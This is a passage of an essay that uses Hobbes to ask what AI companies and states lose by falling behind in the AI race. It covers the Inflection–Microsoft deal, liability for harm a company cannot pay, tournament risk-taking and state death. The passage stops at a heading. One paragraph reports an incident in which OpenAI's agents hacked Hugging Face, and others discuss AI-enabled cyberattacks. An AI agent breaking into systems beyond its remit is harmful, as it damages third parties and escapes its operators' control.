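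The investors' returns are less certain, because the CMA removed the sums from its published decision and the press relied on unnamed sources. Hu and Varghese's *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* reported that the investment firms Greylock and Dragoneer and some other investors would receive one and a half times what they had put in. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff* gives a reported split of $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the promise not to sue. According to Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After Most Employees Go to Microsoft* (2024), Inflection had raised more than $1.5 billion, and its investors would be "made whole". These reports are hard to reconcile, because $650 million could return one and a half times the money on only about $433 million of investment. Either the other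 investors received less, or they got something besides this cash, such as shares in whatever Inflection did next. Reid Hoffman, the third founder, promised all of them a "good outcome", but he also sat on Microsoft's board and had an interest in making the deal look good.

In Hobbes's natural condition, people who join forces against a man who holds good land just take it. Microsoft reportedly paid $30 million so that Inflection, a much weaker company, would not sue, and that promise had value only because Inflection could have gone to court. The state, which Hobbes called a common power, cannot stop the AI race, but it made losing the race much less damaging for Inflection.

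Whether Inflection survived depends on how one defines a company. By Hobbes's definition it clearly did, because it had one representative before the deal and another, its new chief executive Sean White, after it. The CMA, however, treats an enterprise as a set of activities rather than a legal entity. Technology in this field goes out of date quickly without further work, so the team that does the work is the core of the business, and that team had gone to Microsoft. The CMA concluded that at least part of the old Inflection had come under Microsoft's control. Inflection continued under the same name after nearly all its staff had left, whereas a human being cannot survive the loss of nearly all his parts.

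Later in 2024, Amazon and Google made arrangements similar to Inflection's with the start-ups Adept and Character.AI, hiring founders and licensing technology. In all three cases, a much richer company wanted the start-up's people, which may not be true for the next company that falls behind. Microsoft also knew what it was getting, because it had already invested in Inflection and lent it money. If several developers failed at once, or if AI systems could do the engineers' work, such offers would be fewer and worse.

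The CMA decided that hiring a team with the relevant know-how can count as a merger even if no other assets change hands, although it cleared the deal it was reviewing. Blocking such deals might preserve competition, but it would also remove one of the less damaging outcomes available to a losing company, and so give its leaders more reason to fear losing.

In an ordinary purchase the buyer takes the whole company, including its debts. Its owners receive cash or shares, its lenders usually have a claim on a richer company than before, and the buyer decides which staff and models to keep. The founders may stay on as managers, but they can no longer refuse an order. A merger is similar, except that the owners of both companies share the combined company, and founders with enough votes may keep some control. The nearest equivalent in Hobbes is the defeated man in chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, who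 promises to obey the victor in exchange for his life. For most people in a company, though, the change is far less drastic, since they already work for someone else.

### Running out of money

An AI company that runs out of cash and has no buyer goes bankrupt. Hobbes would have expected this to hurt its owners badly. In chapter 22 of *Leviathan*, he says that when a company of merchants borrows from an outsider, every member is liable for the whole debt, because the outsider cannot be expected to know what the members have agreed among themselves. Modern company law usually caps an owner's loss at what he invested, so a shareholder in a bankrupt AI company can lose his whole investment but normally not his house.

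The lenders then have first claim on what is left, which for an AI company may be little. Schneier on Security says that frontier models lose their value within months. This is a particular problem in a bankruptcy, because nobody is improving the model while a court sorts out the claims, and the engineers who could improve it are free to leave. Lenders with a claim on chips or buildings are better off than those who relied on the value of a model. Employees lose their jobs and probably the value of their shares, and the founders lose control to a court, to the creditors or to new owners. The company may still survive, since American law allows a bankrupt business to reorganise its debts and carry on. Schneier on Security has even suggested that the United States should nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them, in which case the models might survive even though the investors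 no longer owned them.

The need for funding is a good argument for the view that second place is fatal. The followers described above survived because somebody kept paying for their next model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, has quadrupled since GPT-4's release. Google and Meta can pay for models with advertising revenue. An independent developer has to keep persuading investors or lenders to fund it, and if they will back only the likely winner, a delay of a few months could leave it without the money to catch up.

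Open models could make this problem much worse. Suppose a new model costs $9 billion to develop and earns $3 billion a month after running costs, until a free model matches it. If free models are four months behind, the first company to release such a model earns $12 billion and makes a profit of $3 billion. A rival that releases an equally good model one month later has only three months of earnings and just breaks even. A rival that is two months late loses $3 billion. If free models were eight months behind, roughly what the LessWrong post's correction would imply, a rival could be five months late and still break even. If they were less than three months behind, even the leader would lose money, which would remove the financial reason to race.

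These invented figures overstate the danger by assuming that all customers leave on the day a free alternative appears, when many have contracts or would rather pay someone else to run the model. They understate it by letting the latecomer charge as much as the leader. Still, they help explain how a company could be a few weeks behind on a chart and in serious trouble. They also suggest that debt matters at least as much as rank. A developer with a rich parent company or years of cash can afford a bad year, but one that has borrowed on the promise of being first has to pay its lenders on a fixed date whether it is first or not.

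Inflection's history is consistent with this argument. Inflection offered Pi for free, and the CMA records a submission that the deal gave its former team the financial resources it needed. But under this argument, only the independent company is certain to lose. Its engineers and some of its technology could go to a competitor that can still pay for the next model.

### When the mission goes with the company

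Founders may reply that they care about their company's purpose, and that money cannot replace it. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, a type of American company that commits itself to a stated purpose besides profit. Inflection AI's *An Inflection point* describes the company's purpose as using AI to improve human well-being and productivity while "working for the common good". Its more concrete aim was to create a personal AI for everyone.

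After the deal, Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024) announced that the company would shift its focus to customised models for commercial customers, and promised no immediate changes to Pi. Five months later, Inflection announced a cap on messages. White, in *Redefining the Future of AI*, still called it a public benefit company. Inflection had kept its legal commitment to doing good, but had lost most of the people who meant to honour it by building a personal AI. They were now at Microsoft, which let them continue with their planned products but had made no such commitment.

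Whether Inflection's mission failed depends on how one states it. Microsoft could give people a helpful AI companion as well as Inflection could, and perhaps better. But if the mission was for Inflection's founders to provide that companion under their own charter and judgment, it ended when they gave up control.

The same ambiguity matters more for a developer whose stated mission is to make powerful AI safe. Suppose it falls behind a rival that is at least as careful. It has lost very little if it wanted safe AI regardless of who built it, and it might even help the rival. If it wanted to be the builder, it has lost what it wanted, but its motive then looks much like what Hobbes called glory. In practice, the founders will usually say that their rivals are less careful, and they may be right. In that case they have reason to fear a particular rival's victory, but they would have no reason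 to mind coming second to a developer they trusted.

A mission can still make a founder behave as if his life were at stake. He may feel bound to stay in the race because he can protect the mission only while he controls the company, and he controls the company only while investors think it can win. Money would not compensate him for falling behind, because it would not buy what he wanted. This is the closest thing in a company to Hobbes's fear of death, and it is felt by a few people at the top rather than by the hundreds or thousands who work for them.

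### If the next lead could last

All this evidence comes from a period when companies that fell behind could catch up, and some people expect that period to end. If AI systems take over AI research, the company with the best system will also have the best researchers, and may improve its next system faster than anyone else. Hobbes's remark that power grows as it goes would then apply literally to AI developers.

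If AI progress speeds up, a lag that is now a minor disadvantage could become an enormous difference in power, even if the number of months between leader and follower stays the same. Suppose a follower is always four months behind in some important ability, such as the amount of useful research a system can do in a day. If this ability doubles once a year, the follower's system can do about 80% of what the leader's can. If it doubles every four months, the follower's system can do half as much as the leader's, and if it doubles every month, one sixteenth as much.

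But in this example the follower still reaches every level four months after the leader. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to use those four months to stop the follower from advancing. It might buy up the available chips, hire the follower's best people, take its customers before it can serve them, or use its AI to attack the follower directly. The first three are ordinary business on a larger scale, and governments can regulate them. If no government could prevent the fourth, companies would lose the protection that makes losing tolerable today.

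The figures so far give only weak support to the idea that leads are becoming permanent. Epoch AI's estimate of the open-model lag rose from three months to four, a small change between two periods of very different length. Interconnects' range of three to seven months since R1 shows no obvious trend. But these figures cover only released models. A company whose AI was speeding up its own research might keep its best system for internal use, and outsiders then could not measure its full lead.

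The evidence that arriving late is fatal would be stronger if the gap between the leader and its followers kept growing for a year or more, including on private tests and with unreleased models counted. We would also expect first place to stop moving between companies, and followers to fall further behind even when they had enough money and chips. OpenAI's long run at the top is not enough evidence, since Anthropic and Google stayed close throughout.

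If the financial argument is right, investors will instead abandon developers with good products soon after they slip a few months behind, even if they have little debt. Lenders will start to charge the second-place company higher interest than the leader. Failed developers will go bankrupt more often than larger competitors buy them, and customers will not return to companies that catch up. Anthropic's revenue is strong evidence against these predictions, at least for a company that stays close to the leader. It is weaker evidence about a company that has fallen a year behind and has to repay a large loan.

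## Why those with little left to lose take more risk

A company can lose only what it owns, so a developer that is running out of money may worry less about causing an accident than it did when it was rich. Poverty does not have this effect in Hobbes's natural condition, where a poor man can lose his life as easily as a rich one. A developer's place in the race also matters, since one that is behind may have no chance of winning unless it takes a gamble that would be foolish for the leader.

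### Harm that a company cannot pay for

Limited liability is a legal cap on what a company's owners can lose, so when a company causes more harm than it can pay for, the victims usually cannot collect the rest from its owners.

Lawyers call someone who cannot pay in full for the harm he has caused "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause an accident that costs $100,000. Owing $100,000 is no worse for him than owing $30,000, because he loses everything in either case. He therefore has no financial reason to consider the other $70,000 when deciding how careful to be. Limited liability makes this problem worse by protecting whatever a company's owners have outside the company, but the problem would exist without it, since nobody can pay more than he has.

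A hypothetical AI company worth $100 billion is deciding whether to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. But the company cannot lose more than the $100 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. If it would earn $2 billion from the release, its expected net gain is $1 billion. Victims would bear the other $99 billion of expected harm without compensation.

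Without limited liability, the owners might decide differently. If they had another $400 billion among them and a court could take all of it, their expected loss would be $5 billion, and they would turn down the $2 billion. Hobbes's merchants, each liable for all of their company's debt, would have had to reason this way. But the owners could still pay for only a twentieth of the harm, and they would accept the risk for a gain of $6 billion.

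Now suppose the company again has limited liability but has fallen behind its rivals, and its value has dropped to $10 billion. The model is as dangerous as before, but the company's expected loss is now $100 million, so it would release the model for a gain of $200 million. In Shavell's model of liability, people who are liable for any harm they cause take less care the less they own, and those who own little enough take none.

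The calculation counts only what the law can make the company pay, and leaves out the conscience of the people who run it and their wish not to live through a disaster they caused. For some developers conscience may matter more, but outsiders cannot easily tell which ones.

Shavell separates the decision to do something dangerous from the decision about how carefully to do it. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on running it safely. The AI company has the same two problems. A safety test that cut its model's risk from 1% to 0.5% would reduce the expected harm by $50 billion, but it would reduce the $100 billion company's own expected loss by only $500 million, so the company would not pay more than that for the test.

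The problem also depends on the rule that courts apply. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Shavell finds that negligence gives a judgment-proof party a stronger reason to be careful, because enough care frees it from liability altogether. If the safety test costs $800 million and courts require it, the AI company will run the test, because that removes its whole expected loss of $1 billion, rather than half of it as under strict liability. But it then pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it remains too willing to release the model. However, a later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability leads to more care when care costs money, as most safety work at an AI company does.

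### Ways to make a company bear more of the harm

Courts sometimes award punitive damages, which are payments beyond what the victim lost. Whether they help depends on why the law is failing to deter people. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish defendants who never come to court from those who come but cannot pay. If only one careless company in four ends up in court, charging it four times the harm can make up for the three that escaped. But multiplying the damages adds no deterrence if the company cannot pay for the harm in the first place, because it loses everything it has whether it owes $10 trillion or $40 trillion.

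Punitive damages might do more good after a small accident that could easily have been a large one. Suppose the carelessness that creates the 1% chance of disaster also creates a 10% chance of a minor accident, for which a court would impose a $30 billion penalty. This adds $3 billion to the company's expected loss, so it gives up the $2 billion gain. The method fails if the disaster comes without warning, and it requires judges to estimate how bad an accident might have been. It also works poorly against a company with little left to lose. A company worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is about $1.1 billion and it still takes the risk.

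Compulsory insurance works differently, because the company pays before anything goes wrong. Judgment-proof companies rarely have a good reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's man with $30,000 bought cover for the whole $100,000, 70% of his premium would pay for losses he would never have borne himself. A law can require him to buy it anyway. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) considers a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm. Without insurance, his expected loss is $1,000. If he has to buy cover of $500,000, a fair premium is $5,000, so he thinks harder about whether the activity is worthwhile.

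Full cover for the AI company would cost $100 billion, and nobody would pay that to earn $2 billion. Even cover for a tenth of the harm would cost $10 billion and stop the release. But an insurer would be hard to find. One that promised to pay $10 trillion but had only $200 billion would itself be judgment-proof. It might sell the policy too cheaply for the same reason the company wanted to release the model, which is that it could not lose more than it had.

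Insurance can also make a company less careful. If the insurer can see what precautions a customer takes, it can charge careful customers less, which gives them a reason to stay careful. If it cannot, the customer pays the same premium however he behaves, and he has less reason to be careful because the insurance covers some of his losses. Shavell points out that insurance can reduce care even when an accident would ruin the customer with or without it. For example, a person with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 left to protect.

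An insurer could probably check whether an AI company locks its server rooms, but it would have more trouble finding out whether engineers take a worrying test result seriously when a release date is near. Similarly, the insurer of Shavell's nuclear utility may not know how well the utility trains its operators.

Shavell finds that when insurers cannot observe how much care companies take, it may be better to let only companies with a minimum level of assets take part. This excludes those with the least to lose, but also some whose projects are worth the risk. A minimum near $10 trillion would shut down almost the whole AI industry. A lower one might be practical, but a company close to the limit would have another reason to fear falling behind, because it could lose the right to compete if its value fell.

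Courts also sometimes make a shareholder pay for harm the company caused. If that shareholder is a rich parent corporation, it has the money to compensate victims and the power to make its subsidiary behave. This would do little about independent developers, which have no parent corporation.

Governments can instead require particular precautions regardless of a company's assets. This depends on the regulator knowing which ones to require, and a company that follows every rule still pays nothing for the risk that remains.

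Finally, a government can threaten managers with prison. Shavell notes that criminal penalties may deter people who would not be careful if only their money were at stake, though imposing them is costly for society. Of these remedies, prison most resembles what keeps people careful in Hobbes, because a manager has as much of his own freedom to lose when the company is nearly bankrupt as when it is rich.

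### Why trailing contestants gamble

A company with plenty of money can still gamble because it is behind. Economists study this behaviour in tournaments. Cambridge Judge Business School's *The 'choke factor'* (2017) describes these as contests in which the organisers fix the rewards in advance, most of the reward goes to those at the top, and only relative performance counts. Patent races are a common example. A World Economic Forum article (2017) suggests that a drug company lagging in one may start to explore riskier projects.

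Suppose two AI developers are competing for one large contract, which will go to the better model, and the leader's model will score 100 on the customer's test. The follower can use a proven method that will score 95, or an untried one that will score 110 one time in five and 70 otherwise. The untried method has a much lower expected score, 78, but it gives the follower its only chance of winning. Scoring 70 is no worse for the follower than scoring 95, since either score loses the contract. If the proven method would score 105, the follower would have no reason to experiment.

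The follower's choice changes if second place is worth something. Suppose winning is worth 1, a model scoring 95 would still find customers worth 0.3, and one scoring 70 would find none. The proven method is now worth 0.3 and the untried one only 0.2. A company has less reason to gamble when it earns more as a close second, so if AI companies can make money from second place, they should be safer as well as richer.

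Debt can work in the opposite direction. Imagine a company that has $6 billion and owes $8 billion. If nothing changes, its lenders take the $6 billion and its shareholders get nothing. Now suppose a project has a one-in-five chance of turning the $6 billion into $14 billion and otherwise loses all of it. The project would reduce the company's expected value to $2.8 billion. The shareholders should still want it, because they would get $6 billion if it succeeded, an expected gain of $1.2 billion, and would be no worse off if it failed. The lenders' expected recovery would fall from $6 billion to $1.6 billion.

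Good evidence on whether real competitors behave this way is hard to find, because researchers usually see only results, and a bad result may come from a risky plan or from a sensible one carried out badly. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, avoided this problem by studying weightlifters. Each athlete has three attempts at each of two kinds of lift, and only his best successful lift of each kind counts. He has to announce the weight before each attempt. A heavier weight improves his score more if he lifts it, but he is more likely to fail. The announcement therefore shows how much risk he meant to take, whether or not he succeeds.

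Genakos and Pagliero used records of 3,763 athletes at the Olympics and at the world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. An athlete in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kg more than he would have in first, which is about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The largest differences between neighbouring places fit the theory well. They were between first and second, where the leader has no one left to overtake, and between third and fourth, where the medals stop.

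But the extra risk shrank below sixth place. Athletes below seventeenth place announced about the same weight as they would have in the lead, probably because they had little hope of catching up even with a very heavy lift. If AI companies behave similarly, those close behind the leader are likely to take the most risk. A developer that has fallen a year behind may prefer to find another business, as Inflection did. Debt could still make it gamble, because its shareholders would then need a large success to recover anything.

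The comparison probably understates the temptation for companies to take risks, since a weightlifter who fails bears nearly all of the consequences himself. Genakos and Pagliero also mention earlier studies in which mutual funds doing badly by mid-year took more risk in the second half. However, *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* looked for the same behaviour among professional teams that had fallen behind after the first stage of a contest, and found no support for it in the data.

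### An experiment on the AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play a simplified AI race, each acting for a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

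Unsafe also paid better in the short run. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit in that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The winner of the race received another 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared this prize.

At the end of the race, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all their earnings from it, depending on their group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced half that chance. Players who tied faced the same risk as winners, and losers faced none. The design comes from a theoretical model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which developers who ignore safety move faster but may suffer a setback.

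Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. In the main analysis of 338 participants from all three groups, people chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both of these risk levels. The researchers also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by which of six coin-flip gambles they picked, to predict their choices, but it did not do so significantly.

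The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than the other two groups, so people may respond to a large enough difference in risk. But more than two-thirds of this group came from South Africa, a larger share than in either of the others, and the difference in choices is no longer significant in the analyses that adjust for differences like this.

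The finding in the title comes from exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not planned before seeing the results. The table below shows how a player's position and his rival's last move were related to his next choice. A negative number under "one step further ahead" means leading players chose Unsafe less often and trailing players more often, as the title implies. A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong by chance if none existed, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.

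| Analysis | One step further ahead | Rival's last move was Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | +0.106 (*p* between 0.05 and 0.1) | +0.863 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Simple, with the player's first move | +0.065 (*p* above 0.1) | +0.832 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Detailed | −0.238 (*p* = 0.113) | +0.640 (*p* = 0.001) |
| Detailed, with the player's first move | −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) | +0.607 (*p* = 0.002) |
| Model registered in advance | −0.286 (*p* = 0.064) | +0.282 (*p* = 0.057) |

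The detailed analyses let the effect of position vary with what both players did in the previous round, and the negative numbers apply only when both had chosen Safe. If only the player himself had chosen Unsafe, the effect changes to about +0.2 (the sum of the relevant figures), so players who were further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. The evidence for this change (*p* = 0.016 and 0.011) is stronger than the evidence for the effect in the title.

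The rules of the game make position hard to interpret. Both players move every round, and Unsafe always moves a player further than Safe, so the player in front is always the one who has chosen Unsafe more often. People who like choosing Unsafe will therefore tend to be ahead and to keep choosing it. This may explain the positive numbers in the simple analyses, and it could also hide a real tendency to take risks when falling behind.

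A trailing player also has a reason to choose Unsafe that is unrelated to catching up. If he expects to lose, he can collect the higher payment in each round without facing the penalty, which applies only to players who win or tie. In the 90% group, a player could even expect to earn more by staying behind. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player who does the same will tie and can expect to keep 6.8 units. If he chooses Safe once and Unsafe afterwards, he finishes half a step behind and can expect 16.6.

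For these reasons the title claims too much. "Drives" implies a cause, but Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their numbers do not show that one round's choice caused the next. A player's position predicts his choices in the expected direction in some analyses and in the opposite direction in others, and only one result in the expected direction has a p-value below 0.05. The experiment gives little support to the view that falling behind is the main influence on players' choices, though it does not rule out some effect.

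The rival's last move is a better predictor of whether a player will choose Unsafe. In the detailed analyses, a player who had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if his rival had chosen Unsafe. The result is weaker in the preregistered model, which accounts for some pairs being more inclined to Unsafe than others, so part of the relationship may come from differences between pairs. Still, it suggests that people in a race cut corners in response to a rival who does. This is closer to Hobbes's diffidence than to the desperation of someone with nothing left to lose.

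The stakes were also very small. A player who suffered the setback still kept the £2 paid to everyone for taking part, and players' choices could not harm anyone outside the game. So we cannot infer from the experiment how people would behave if their lives were at stake, or if strangers would bear most of the damage.

### Whose loss it is

In Hobbes's account, the fear of death restrains people because the loss is total and they bear it themselves. A man who attacks his neighbour may die, and he cannot limit that loss in advance or shift part of it to others. An AI company can lose no more than its own value, however much harm it causes. Much of that loss falls on investors and lenders who may have had no say in the decision, and the victims bear any harm that exceeds the company's value.

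Hobbes recognised that even the fear of death can fail to deter people. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, he says that men who have already rebelled or committed a capital crime, and who expect to die for it, are free to join together and defend themselves. They already face death, so the threat of further punishment doesn't deter them. A developer close to bankruptcy is in a similar position, but its managers, unlike the rebels, are not fighting for their lives. They would survive the bankruptcy and are gambling largely with what belongs to other people.

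## What a state loses when it falls behind

A state that loses the AI race has no lenders to absorb its losses and no richer competitor to buy it out. If rivals regularly conquered states that fell behind, governments would have much more reason than companies to feel the fear of violent death that Hobbes described. History gives some idea of how often such states have been conquered.

### How states have died

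State death is the loss of a state's independence through conquest, annexation, union or dissolution. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal uses a narrower test in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022): a state has died when it formally loses control over its foreign policy to another state. By her count, a state disappeared about every three years from 1816 to 1945, and about a quarter of all states died violently in that period. The world then had about a third as many states as it has now, perhaps 65, so a typical state's risk of dying was roughly one in 200 per year. A person with the same yearly risk of being killed would have about an 80% chance of living another 40 years. Hobbes's natural condition sounds much more dangerous than that. But the risk to states adds up over two centuries, and half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, according to the publisher's summary of Fazal's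 *State Death*.

*State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others. Each rival feared that the other would take the buffer, and neither could credibly promise to leave it alone. Rivals acted on this fear, which Hobbes called diffidence, when Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves in the eighteenth century and when Japan annexed Korea after fighting China and Russia.

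After 1945 violent state death almost stopped. North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990 before a US-led coalition drove it out. Fazal also counts some occupations as violent state deaths, such as those after the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, although the United States wanted to replace those countries' governments and did not change their borders. States now disappear more often by agreement. The Weaker Party's *what's the difference?* (2022) quotes Fazal's book, which says that voluntary unions, as in Germany and Yemen, and voluntary dissolutions, as in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union, far outpace violent deaths.

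By the 1980s, the Soviet Union's economy and computer industry were well behind those of the United States. In 1991 it ceased to exist without being invaded, while it still had thousands of nuclear weapons. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that sovereignty is "subject to violent death, by foreign war", and that it also carries the seeds of a natural death through discord at home. Historians dispute how much backwardness contributed to the Soviet collapse, but a government that remembers it might fear falling behind even without expecting an invasion. Britain is a more comforting example. The United States overtook it as the leading industrial power in the late nineteenth century, and Britain later lost its empire but kept its independence.

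Fazal credits the decline of conquest mainly to a norm against taking another state's territory by force. The United States was strong enough to enforce it after the Second World War. She adds that nuclear weapons made the great powers keener to avoid war, and that trade gave countries access to each other's resources without fighting. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 put the norm under its worst strain since 1945. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls the invasion an outlier, because Russia tried to take an entire sovereign country, but warns that other powers may be more tempted by conquest if Russia keeps some of the territory. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had claimed for years that Ukraine was not a real state, and Ukraine's level of technology had little to do with the attack. But if the norm fails, any weak state will lose one of its main protections, including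 one that is weak because it fell behind in technology.

### The colonial exception

States that had fallen behind lost their independence in the colonial conquests. European armies of the nineteenth century had steamships, rifled artillery and eventually machine guns, and they took most of Africa and much of Asia from states that had few or none of these. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army killed more than 10,000 opponents and lost about 50 men. *Before Colonization*, in the Asian Review of Books, describes a study by Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths of non-Western states, whose number fell after 1816–20. Many of these states, from Fiji to Korea and Cambodia, lost their independence and later regained it, usually when colonial rule ended.

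Better weapons made these conquests easier, but they do not fully explain which states fell. Fazal finds that African and Asian countries that had only commercial treaties with the imperial powers were more likely to lose their independence than countries in Latin America and the Middle East, which hosted the powers' embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and Fazal says such slights often came before an invasion. The Sikh army that defended Punjab had artillery about as good as the British East India Company's, but it lost two wars in the 1840s, partly because its leaders were divided.

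Some states caught up in time. Japan could not keep out an American naval squadron in 1853, but it bought and copied Western weapons, and in 1905 it defeated Russia. Ethiopia used imported rifles and artillery to beat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Korea began to modernise later than Japan, and Japan annexed it in 1910.

Being behind was most dangerous for a state when the gap was wide, a stronger power wanted its land, and nobody else was likely to object. Hobbes's farmer was in danger for much the same reasons when his neighbour gathered ten friends. Since 1945, fewer powers have wanted other states' land, and more have objected when somebody took it. AI could bring this danger back if it opened a gap as wide as the colonial one in much less time than the 50 years Japan had to catch up.

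### What a state can lose and still live

The philosopher Baruch Spinoza compared independent states to men in the natural condition, but noted in his *Political Treatise* (1677) that a man has to sleep every night, often falls ill and finally grows old, whereas a commonwealth can keep watch all the time. The international relations theorist Hedley Bull added in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that a single act can kill a man for good, while war has only occasionally wiped out a defeated people. Fazal's figures support him, since about half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back.

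A state that falls behind in AI would probably lose bargaining power first. It would have less to offer its allies, accept worse terms of trade, and give way more often in disputes because it expected to lose a fight. Hobbes would not call this death. In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, he says that the number of people needed for security depends on the enemy they fear. They are safe enough if the enemy's advantage is not so obvious that it tempts him to attack. A state can therefore be weaker than its rival and still protect its people, as long as the rival would find a war uncertain or damaging.

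Economic dependence is harder to classify. Hobbes says in chapter 18 that a sovereign may give away the power to coin money or to buy first in the markets and still protect his subjects, but he may not give away the army, because without it nobody can enforce the laws. By this test, a government that buys its office software and medical AI from abroad is still sovereign. But if its army cannot fight without a foreign company's model, it has in effect given the army away, because the supplier can switch the model off. Hobbes also thought a sovereign must control which doctrines people are taught, so he would have worried about a population that took most of its advice from another country's AI.

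A state can also keep its government and lose its autonomy, if a stronger state decides what that government may do. In chapter 21, Hobbes says that if a defeated monarch becomes the victor's subject, his people must obey the victor. If the monarch is only a prisoner, he is still sovereign, and his people should go on obeying the officials he appointed. Hobbes would therefore judge a state by whether its government had submitted, and he might count some states as dead that are still on the map. The Soviet Union installed a friendlier government in Hungary in 1956, and Vietnam installed one in Cambodia after invading it in 1978. Fazal treats both as interference in another state's affairs that left its borders more or less intact, but Hobbes might well have called them conquests.

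Losing control of one's own regime comes closest to the violent death Hobbes had in mind, because rulers who lose power can be killed. The United States overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003, and an Iraqi court had him hanged three years later. In 2011 Libyan rebels killed Muammar Gaddafi after Western air forces had helped them defeat his army. Managers of a bankrupt company don't face this danger, and an American president who lost a technology race could expect at worst to lose an election. A dictator who expects to end like Gaddafi may take risks with his country that its people would never choose.

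Even a state that wins the race may lose its system of government. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that an AI able to defeat foreign armies would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, and so make a coup much more likely. Hobbes might have accepted such a coup if the new rulers kept the peace. But many Americans who want to win the race say they want to protect liberal democracy, which a coup could end.

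### Routes to a decisive advantage

The record since 1945 would not reassure a government that thought AI could make all its defences useless. Such a government would fear a rival gaining what writers on AI call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every other state. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that AI could provide such a lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024). His example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition some 20 or 30 years ahead in military technology destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost very few soldiers. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

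The main obstacle is nuclear deterrence. A state with nuclear weapons can threaten to destroy an attacker's cities even after it has lost the war, if some of its weapons survive the first strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports worries that AI might find submarines and mobile missile launchers so that an attacker could destroy them, or help build a missile defence that lets nothing through. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) is among the papers that raise this possibility.

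Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons in different places, and an attacker attempting such a first strike has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The attacker would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90%, it would need about a 99.95% chance of destroying each one. But this assumes that each weapon survives or fails independently. If the attacker could disable the system that carries launch orders, it might stop all 200 at once.

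Cyberattacks are therefore a separate way for a state to lose. A state whose AI could break into any network might shut down a rival's communications, power grid and weapons at the same time. It might even do so secretly, so that the rival entered a crisis without knowing it had already lost. AI agents can break into a company. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations by OpenAI and the research organisation METR of an incident this summer in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A nuclear power's command system should be much harder to break into. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe that very few cyberattacks have had a large effect, even in wars involving the states with the best hackers.

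AI could also invent new weapons, or let a state build familiar ones, such as drones, in enormous numbers. Some of the analysts Rendall and colleagues cite expect this to favour attackers, because a new biological weapon may be easier to invent than to defend against. But a biological weapon would be poorly suited to conquest unless the attacker could protect its own people.

A country might even become dominant without attacking anyone, a possibility Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought considers in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025). If AI can do most work, including research, a larger economy can run more AI systems, which make it grow faster. A leading country's percentage lead would then grow even if it stayed only one year ahead, as an AI company's would if progress sped up.

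If two economies follow the same path of accelerating growth a year apart, the leader's relative advantage grows over time. In a simple model, output is proportional to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of years left until output would become infinite. When the leader is ten years from that point, its economy is 10% larger than the follower's. At one year it is twice as large, and at about five weeks it is 11 times as large. No real economy can grow without limit, and the follower will start to catch up once the leader slows down. By then, though, the leader may have bought most of what it needs to stay in front, and it may be able to afford defences that the follower's missiles cannot get through.

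### Why a lead may not be enough

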